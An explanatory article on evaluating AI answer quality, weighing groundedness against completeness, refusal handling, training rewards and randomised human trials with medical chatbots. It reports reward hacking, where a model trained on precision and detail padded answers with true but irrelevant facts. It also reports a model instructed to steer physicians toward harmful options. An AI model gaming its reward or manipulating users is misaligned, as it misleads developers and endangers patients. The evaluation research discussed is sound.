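Some evidence suggests that more grounded answers tend to be less useful. Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) tested four early AI search engines on 1,450 queries in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, the paper from which Self-RAG takes the term "perceived utility". Annotators rated how helpful and informative each answer was on a scale from 1 to 5, then checked its citations.

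| Engine | Perceived utility | Citations that support their sentence | Sentences with full support |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouChat | 4.62 | 63.6% | 11.1% |
| Perplexity | 4.56 | 72.7% | 68.7% |
| NeevaAI | 4.48 | 72.0% | 67.6% |
| Bing Chat | 4.34 | 89.5% | 58.7% |

The correlation between the first two columns is −0.96. Liu and colleagues suggest that copying explains it. Copied text nearly always has support, but it may not answer the question. Bing Chat's sentences were the closest to the wording of the pages it cited. When the researchers asked it whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, it copied well-supported sentences about biological evolution.

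The −0.96 correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. With only four engines, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0 to almost −1, and all four ratings lie within 0.28 points of each other on a five-point scale. The share of citations that hold up also isn't quite a measure of groundedness, since an engine can make many claims without citing anything. The share of fully supported sentences is a closer measure, and its correlation with perceived utility is only about −0.5, mostly because of YouChat. All four engines date from early 2023, so the figures are dated, but they show that readers can like answers whose sources they haven't yet checked.

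The human scores from TREC 2025 cover more systems and replace perceived utility with strict vital recall. These six, from the results of Upadhyay and colleagues, show the range:

| System | Support (17 questions) | Strict vital recall (22 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| no-llm-refined | 0.84 | 0.06 |
| IDACCS-hybrid-gpt4-1 | 0.79 | 0.19 |
| IDACCS-nugg-gpt-4-1 | 0.48 | 0.29 |
| Kun-Third | 0.36 | 0.39 |
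| KG-AG-1 | 0.16 | 0.26 |
| e5_monot5_searchR1 | about 0.1 | 0.09 |

Of the 20 systems that people scored on both support and vital recall, no-llm-refined had the highest support but the lowest vital recall, so choosing by support alone would have selected a system that left out 94% of the vital facts. Kun-Third had the highest vital recall, but its support score was less than half that of no-llm-refined.

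Groundedness and completeness seem to be largely separate in these results, so a developer can hope to improve both. The top four rows look like a trade-off, but the systems in the bottom two, KG-AG-1 and e5_monot5_searchR1, had poor support without greater completeness. Across all 20 systems, the correlation between groundedness and completeness is about −0.14, and removing just one system, no-llm-refined, changes it to about +0.14.

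The assessors judged support and nuggets on different numbers of questions, so the columns don't cover exactly the same answers. The scoring also counts a sentence without a citation as unsupported, so some low support scores may reflect missing citations rather than invented facts.

### Profiles, means and gates

Suppose the shop's system produces a new reply, Answer E: "You can return a laptop within 30 days with proof of purchase. If you have opened it, we refund 70% of the price. We also accept returns by post." It states all three vital facts, but the policy doesn't mention returns by post.

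| | Answer A | Answer E |
|---|---|---|
| Groundedness | 2/2 = 1 | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| Strict vital recall | 1/3 = 0.33 | 3/3 = 1 |
| Mean of the two | 0.67 | 0.88 |
| With a gate of 0.9 on groundedness | Passes | Fails |

The mean favours Answer E. A gate, which rejects any answer that scores below a minimum on one measure before the other scores are used, favours Answer A. A profile reports both scores and leaves the choice to the reader.

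Which answer is better depends on whether the shop accepts returns by post. If it does, Answer E is better in every way that matters to the customer. If it doesn't, a customer may post a £1,000 laptop to a shop that won't take it. We can't determine this from groundedness, because an unsupported claim may still be true.

**Gates** make sense when a single unsupported claim could do serious harm and the reader can't easily check it, such as a drug dose or a legal precedent. Microsoft's *Define good output quality*, a guide for designers, recommends checking grounding first, and checking completeness, relevance, usefulness and transparency only if the output passes. In its example, meeting notes record that a team discussed delaying a launch but made no decision. An AI summary that lists the delay as a decision and names someone to update the plan looks very helpful, and a reader could easily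 act on it.

A gate that checks only groundedness rewards evasive answers, so Cheng and colleagues' FACTS Grounding test has a second gate that checks whether an answer sufficiently addresses the request. Answer A would probably pass both gates.

The cut-off needs thought, because a gate of 0.9 is stricter with short answers. It allows one unsupported claim in an answer with ten claims but none in an answer with four. It can also be unrealistic, since the highest average support score that people gave any system at TREC 2025 was 0.84.

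**Means** make sense when a gain on one score can make up for a loss on the other. For a chatbot that suggests gifts, one invented detail among many good ideas may be acceptable. The weights should reflect that judgement. In the laptop example, both answers score about 0.82 when vital recall has 27% of the weight, and Answer E scores higher when vital recall has more.

When two scores are averaged with equal weights, the one that varies more across systems has more influence on the ranking. At TREC 2025, support scores ranged from nearly 0 to 0.84, while vital recall ranged only from 0.06 to 0.39, so support dominates their mean. The system with the worst vital recall, no-llm-refined, averages 0.45 and beats the system with the best, Kun-Third, which averages 0.38. The harmonic mean, which stays low if either score is low, reverses the order, giving no-llm-refined 0.11 and Kun-Third 0.38.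 Rescaling the scores to have the same spread, as Self-RAG does with the weight on its usefulness token, would also reduce the imbalance.

**Profiles** are useful for improving a system. A developer who sees "groundedness 3/4, vital recall 3/3" for Answer E knows to look for an unsupported claim, and deleting the sentence about the post raises groundedness to 1 while vital recall stays at 1. Answer A instead needs its missing facts added. A profile doesn't rank systems when each is better on a different score, so choosing between them still requires a rule.

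For a returns chatbot, it is reasonable to report the profile and gate only the errors that could cost customers money. An answer fails if it makes an unsupported claim that someone might act on, or if it leaves out a vital fact. Answers A and E both fail, but the shop can fix one of them by removing a sentence, so it doesn't have to choose between them as they are.

### Where refusals belong

A refusal can cause problems for any of these rules. The reply "I can't find that information, so please ask in a branch" makes no claims about returns, so its groundedness is 0 ÷ 0, which is undefined. Software may record it as 0, as 1 or not at all. If the software records 1, a system can pass a groundedness gate by refusing every question.

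A refusal is the best reply available when the shop's documents don't contain the answer, and scoring it 0 would push developers towards systems that guess. When the documents do contain the answer, a refusal fails the customer, and a vital recall of 0 is fair. The shop should therefore report the refusal rate separately for test questions its documents can answer and those they can't. It can then leave refusals out of the average groundedness score without hiding them.

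Leaving refusals out without reporting them makes systems hard to compare. NeevaAI declined to answer 22.7% of Liu and colleagues' queries, while the other three engines each declined fewer than 0.5%. A system that skips hard questions could score better on the ones it answers, although the researchers did not find that this happened.

Some replies are partly refusals. If the policy gave the 30-day limit but not the refund rule, the best answer would state the limit and add that the policy doesn't say how much the shop refunds for an opened laptop. The customer would then know what to ask before opening the box. An evaluator can credit this by adding a nugget such as "says that the refund amount is unclear" to the list for that question.

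### What happens when a model trains on one score

The choice of score has larger effects when developers use it as a reward in training, because the model learns to raise that score by any available route. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, measured this with a small model, Llama 3.1 8B. (They work at Meta and the University of Washington and are not the team that tested judges' sensitivity.) Their reward has three parts:

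reward = supported claims ÷ (all claims + 1) + λ × log(1 + supported claims) + μ × preferred

The first part rewards precision, the share of claims that web searches support. The second rewards detail, with a smaller gain for each extra claim. In the third, "preferred" is 1 if an LLM judge prefers the answer to one from the original model, and 0 otherwise. The researchers call this part relevance, although the judge's choice also depends on general quality. The weights λ and μ set how much detail and relevance count.

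They trained the model with different parts of the reward switched on and averaged the results over six sets of questions. The last column shows how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's.

| Reward | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Preferred to the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
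| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three, low weight on detail | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, high weight on detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

Training on precision alone made the answers much better supported, but the judge found them less helpful. Adding a reward for detail made them even less helpful, although precision and the number of supported claims both rose. A developer who tracked only precision and detail would have considered that training run a great success. The model had learned to include true but general statements that had little to do with the question. In an early experiment, when asked who Leon Wildes is, the model replied that he is an immigration lawyer, said that it had few details, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

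The relevance part fixed most of this, and precision was less than two points lower than with training on precision alone. But the problem came back when detail had a high weight.

The laptop answers show why the third part matters. On precision alone, Answer A gets 2 ÷ 3, or 0.67, and Answer E gets 3 ÷ 5, or 0.60, so training would favour Answer A, which leaves out the refund rule. Suppose λ is 0.01 and μ is 0.1, and the judge prefers Answer E, but not Answer A, to the original model's reply. Answer A's reward is 0.68 and Answer E's is 0.71, so the judge's preference puts Answer E ahead.

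That dependence is also a weakness, because no part of the reward contains a list of vital facts. An omission affects the reward only if the judge detects it, and judges often don't. Chen and colleagues also had no human ratings to confirm that people would find the answers more helpful. Their results show that a reward for precision can make answers less helpful, as assessed by a judge, but they don't show that the combined reward prevents decisive omissions.

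Developers can build the order of priority into the training examples instead of adding scores together. In *RAGferee*, Coman, Sorodoc and colleagues trained reward models for RAG on about 4,000 pairs of answers, each with one answer marked as better. If the documents could answer the question, the better answer had to address it with support from the documents, while the worse answer either didn't address it or did so without support. If the documents couldn't answer the question, the better answer was a refusal. These rules work much like gates, but none of them requires an answer to be complete.

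They then tested how often each model scored the better answer in a pair higher, where guessing would be right half the time. They compared against the best general-purpose reward model among their baselines.

| What the better answer does | General-purpose model | RAGferee (24B) |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses when the documents lack the answer | 23.2% | 81.6% |
| Stays faithful to the documents (questions) | 76.8% | 87.2% |
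| Is more concise (questions) | 43.5% | 76.5% |
| Is more complete (questions) | 64.4% | 65.6% |
| Is more complete (summaries) | 69.7% | 65.3% |
| All categories | 59.7% | 75.2% |

The overall gain of 15.5 points came from refusals, faithfulness and conciseness. Completeness barely improved for questions and got worse for summaries, as one might expect, since the pairs never required the better answer to be more complete. Someone who saw only the overall figure could easily assume the new model was better at everything.

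The reward model also needed access to the documents. When Coman and colleagues trained the same model on the same kind of pairs without the documents, its overall accuracy fell to 56.9%. A shop training a reward model for its chatbot would therefore need to include its policy with every pair. It would also need pairs in which both answers are grounded and on topic, but only one tells the customer about the 70% refund.

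## Testing whether the answer helped the person who used it

Every score so far rates the answer itself rather than its effect on the reader. The most direct test of usefulness is to give people a task, vary the answer or tool they get, and measure what they decide or do.

Suppose the shop recruits people who don't know its returns policy and asks them to imagine they have just bought a £1,000 laptop. They aren't sure they like it, and they want to be able to get all their money back. They can open the box tonight or try the same model on display at a branch tomorrow. A random half of them read Answer A, and the rest read Answer B, which adds only the 70% rule. Everyone then says whether they would open the box, and how much they would expect back if they returned the opened laptop next week.

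### What the test needs

The people who read Answer A are the control group. Some of them will leave the box sealed out of caution, so the shop needs to compare the share who do so in each group to judge the effect of Answer B.

Many trials vary the tool instead of the answer. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a randomised trial of beginners doing laboratory tasks, one group could use only the internet, while the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Participants were not allowed to study the topics between sessions, as studying could have blurred the comparison. A trial like this can show whether a tool beats what people had before, but not which part of its answers made the difference. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a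 trial that varies the answer by giving some physicians AI advice with errors and others advice without them. Checking a usefulness score requires this second kind of control, because the score is supposed to distinguish better answers from worse ones.

The researchers also need to know in advance which outcome of the task is good. Here, the good outcome is that the person leaves the box sealed and expects £700 if they open it. If the researchers judge the outcome from written records instead, they may miss what the answer left out, because the records can leave it out too. According to *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery* (2026), reviewers in earlier studies of AI in working clinics read the patient's file afterwards, which can't show what the clinician missed or chose not to write down. In this study, other physicians instead assessed the same patients independently, without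 knowing which care had involved AI, and the researchers also used medical test results.

The last requirement is to record the answer's content separately from what the person understood from it. If someone opens the box after reading Answer B, the shop will want to know whether the person overlooked the rule or understood it and opened the box anyway.

### Members of the public with medical questions

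Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) ran a large test with all of these features in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about everyday health problems and revised them until they agreed on the right level of care, on a five-point scale from self-care to an ambulance. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, listed the conditions each scenario might involve.

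The researchers then randomly assigned 1,298 people in the UK to four groups. Three groups each had a chatbot based on a different model: GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, which searches the internet before it answers. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or trusted websites such as the NHS's. For one or two scenarios, each participant chose a level of care and named the conditions behind that choice. The researchers collected 600 responses from each group.

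The models did well when the researchers gave them the full scenario and asked the same questions directly. The table shows how often at least one relevant condition appeared at each stage.

| Model | Model alone | Mentioned to the participant in conversation | Named in the participant's final response |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | Under 34.5% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | Under 34.5% |
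| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | Under 34.5% |

The control group did better than all three, with 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition. The models alone chose the right level of care 56.3% of the time on average. People using them did so less than 44.2% of the time, which was not significantly different from the control group.

Much of the first drop in the table happened because people didn't tell the chatbot enough. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that 16 began with only part of the necessary information. In seven of those, the person mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes in response to a question from the model. The models also gave inconsistent advice. Two people described a subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding around the brain) in very similar words, and one got the correct advice to seek emergency care while the other got advice to lie down in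 a dark room.

The second drop matters most for scoring, because by then the relevant condition was already on the screen. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34.0% of these were correct. Participants named an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were correct, so they did hardly better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random.

The results for naming conditions probably understate how useful the chatbots were. A person can go to the right hospital department without knowing the name of their condition, and someone who has just searched the NHS website has a list of names in front of them. The level of care people chose is closer to what would affect a patient, and the chatbots neither clearly improved nor clearly worsened that choice.

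The models also date from 2024. Newer ones would surely do better on their own, but Bean and colleagues think it is unclear whether people using them would do better too.

### Physicians who left out good advice

A trial from April 2026 used a much newer model and expert users. Wu and colleagues, whose benchmark supplied the cases, recruited 101 US physicians in general practice, internal medicine and similar fields. Each wrote management plans for six patients, with two plans under each of three conditions:

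- conventional resources, meaning internet searches and medical references but no AI tools
- a chat window with GPT-5.4
- any resource they liked, including commercial AI tools for clinicians

This is a crossover design, in which every participant works under every condition, so differences in skill between physicians largely cancel out. The order of conditions varied between physicians in case they improved with practice. The design needs a new case each time because people can't unlearn what they have learned from an answer, so the shop couldn't show the same person Answer B and then Answer A.

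The 606 plans were graded the same way as the AI systems' own answers. Physicians scored higher in both conditions that allowed AI than with conventional resources, though Wu and colleagues call the gains modest. Some physicians ignored the AI when they had it. Those who used it outscored those who didn't by a wider margin, but they may also have been more skilled or had easier cases, so comparing physicians by assigned condition is the fairer test of whether access helped.

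Physicians with AI still scored lower than many AI systems did alone. To find out why, the researchers compared GPT-5.4's advice with the final plans in the 222 cases where a physician had sent it at least one message. The physicians often left out appropriate recommendations from the model, but they also included appropriate actions it had missed. Adding all of the model's recommendations to the physicians' plans would have produced higher scores than either achieved separately. Physicians sent an average of 1.8 messages per case, and those who sent more did no better.

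Physicians may have accepted some of the advice without writing it in their plans, and the grader is strict about actions that a plan only implies. For example, a physician might not write down a routine follow-up appointment that they would certainly arrange. The plans were also for written cases, so we don't know how they would have affected the patients.

A meta-analysis of 106 experiments in which people worked with AI found a similar pattern, according to the medical reference service epocrates. Working together improved results when the people were better than the model, but worsened results when the model was better, presumably compared with the model working alone.

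An average gain may also not reduce the most harmful errors. BIDMC's *Better Together* (2025), a statement from a Boston hospital, reports on an earlier randomised trial in which physicians with a chatbot scored higher on hypothetical cases. Their responses had the potential for mild to moderate harm in 3.7% of cases, compared with 5.3% for physicians without it, but the potential for severe harm was almost the same in both groups. The physicians with the chatbot also spent nearly two minutes longer on each case, which a score based only on the answer's text would not include.

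### Information given and information used

A completeness score measures the information an answer contains, but people in both trials used much less than they were given. Even if every correct condition named by GPT-4o users in the UK study came from the chatbot, they used a correct suggestion only about half the time (34.5 ÷ 65.7).

An evaluator can separate the two by recording three things for each person who takes the laptop test:

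| Does the answer state the 70% rule? | Does the person expect £700? | Do they leave the box sealed? | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | The answer omits the rule |
| Yes | No | No | They overlooked or misunderstood it |
| Yes | Yes | No | They understood it, but it didn't change their decision |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | The rule probably helped |

Strict vital recall gives the last three rows the same score. In the second row, the answer needs to present the rule differently, such as by putting it in the first sentence, cutting the text around it or writing "you would lose £300" instead of "we refund 70%". The third row may not be a failure, since a real customer might reasonably decide that trying the laptop at home is worth the risk. That is why the imaginary customer in the task wants a full refund.

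Neither trial varied the order, emphasis or length of the answers, so they don't show which of these changes would help. They do suggest that listing several possibilities is a poor way to convey the right one. An answer that names five conditions, one of them correct, gets full marks for including it but leaves the reader to pick it out, which is the hardest part of the task. An evaluator could require the answer to say which possibility is most likely, or which one the reader should rule out first.

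The trials are also a reason to test with questions people really write, because participants often left out information that a model has when it gets the full scenario. The shop's testers might type "I opened my laptop yesterday, can I return it for a full refund?", while most customers just ask whether they can return a laptop.

### Who takes part, and what counts as success

Random assignment makes the groups comparable, but the participants may still differ from the people who will use the system. Wu and colleagues recruited through social media and mailing lists, and 47 of their 101 physicians already used AI often or every day. Bean and colleagues matched their groups to the UK population, but their participants came from an online research platform and only imagined having symptoms. People who drop out can also distort the results. In the UK study, 101 people left after the survey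 stage, but at similar rates in all four groups.

These differences can change the conclusion. AI helped physicians in one trial but didn't help the public in the other. The trials also used different models and tasks, so we can't tell how much of the difference in results was due to expertise. The shop should recruit people like its customers, not its own staff, who would know about the deduction whichever answer they read.

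A more serious objection is that an outcome test can reward persuasion. This happens when researchers don't know which decision is best and count an answer as successful if people follow it, feel confident or say they are satisfied. Two participants in the UK study seem to have trusted the chatbot because it came across as human, and one said "the AI seemed pretty confident". Expertise doesn't reliably protect people from this. Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues (2026), in *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence*, found that a model instructed to steer physicians towards harmful options often succeeded, and that most of those it misled reported nothing unusual.

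The shop would make this mistake if it measured how many people bought a laptop after the chat, because Answer A might well lead to more sales. The outcome it measures has to matter to the customer, such as how much money they lose.

Some questions, such as whether to accept a job in another city, have no outcome that experts could agree is right. Researchers can still test whether people understood the relevant facts, for example by asking them what the move would cost and what they would give up. A test of understanding measures less than the decision itself would, but its scores are harder to raise by persuasion alone.

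### How many people to recruit

Outcome tests are too slow to run on every version of a chatbot. Bean and colleagues needed seven doctors to prepare the scenarios and almost eight weeks to collect the data. In the biology trial, the tool changed during the test because the companies released new models on days 28 and 35 and the researchers gave participants access to them.

A test of a single answer can be much smaller. If the outcome is a yes or no, such as whether someone leaves the box sealed, a standard formula gives the number of people needed:

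people per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of each group that the researchers expect to succeed. The 1.96 gives a 5% chance of finding a difference when there is none, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the expected size.

Suppose the shop expects 40% of people to leave the box sealed after reading Answer A and 60% after reading Answer B:

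people per group = 7.84 × (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.4) ÷ 0.2² = 7.84 × 0.48 ÷ 0.04 = 94.08

Rounding up, the shop needs 95 people in each group, or 190 in total. Paying them £2.25 each, the rate in the UK study, would cost about £430, plus the platform's fees and staff time. Smaller differences cost far more to detect because they require more people. If the shop expected Answer B to raise the share only to 50%, it would need 385 people in each group.

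Readers can use the same formula to estimate how large an effect a published study could detect. With 600 responses per group and success rates near 43%, the UK study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about eight percentage points in the success rate for choosing a level of care. If a chatbot improved people's choices by three or four points, the study could easily have missed it. The detectable difference is probably a little larger than eight points, because the formula assumes that every response comes from a different person and many participants gave two.

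### Checking a cheaper score

A small outcome test is most useful for finding out whether a score that the shop can calculate every day deserves its trust. The shop picks answers for which the score makes a clear prediction, then sees whether people's decisions agree. Three comparisons would test strict vital recall quite thoroughly:

| Comparison | Strict vital recall | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
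| Answer A and Answer B | 1/3 and 2/3 | More people should leave the box sealed after Answer B |
| Answer A and Answer C | 1/3 and 2/3 | Recall rises just as much, but neither answer has the refund rule, so decisions about the box may not improve |
| Answer B and a 200-word version with the rule at the end | 2/3 and 2/3 | If fewer people leave the box sealed after the long version, recall is missing the effect of length or position |

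This takes four groups, or 380 people in total if the expected differences are 20 points. Three comparisons raise the chance of at least one false alarm to as much as 15%, so the shop should decide beforehand which comparison matters most. If Answer B helps and Answer C doesn't, the shop has a good reason to give the refund rule more weight than the proof of purchase, at least for customers who haven't opened the box.

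To check the score more generally, the shop needs several questions, with a higher-scoring and a lower-scoring answer to each. For each question, it can then plot the gain in score against the gain in correct decisions. Bean and colleagues made a similar check on two substitutes for human participants, and both failed. One was a set of medical exam questions on the same conditions as the scenarios. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions while fewer than 20% of the people using it succeeded.

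The other substitute was a language model playing the patient. These simulated patients chose the right level of care 57.3% of the time, much more often than the real participants, and their results varied much less. For 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, they were either right in all ten attempts or wrong in all ten. If their scores had predicted human scores well, people would also have scored about ten points higher on a scenario where the simulated patients scored ten points higher, giving a slope of 1. The actual slopes were between 0.20 and 0.33 for the level of care, and about zero or slightly negative for naming conditions.

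With only ten scenarios, those slopes are imprecise (0.33 ± 0.25 for GPT-4o, for example). A shop that tests a dozen questions will have the same problem. It can expect to spot a nearly useless score, but probably not to tell which of two reasonable scores is better.
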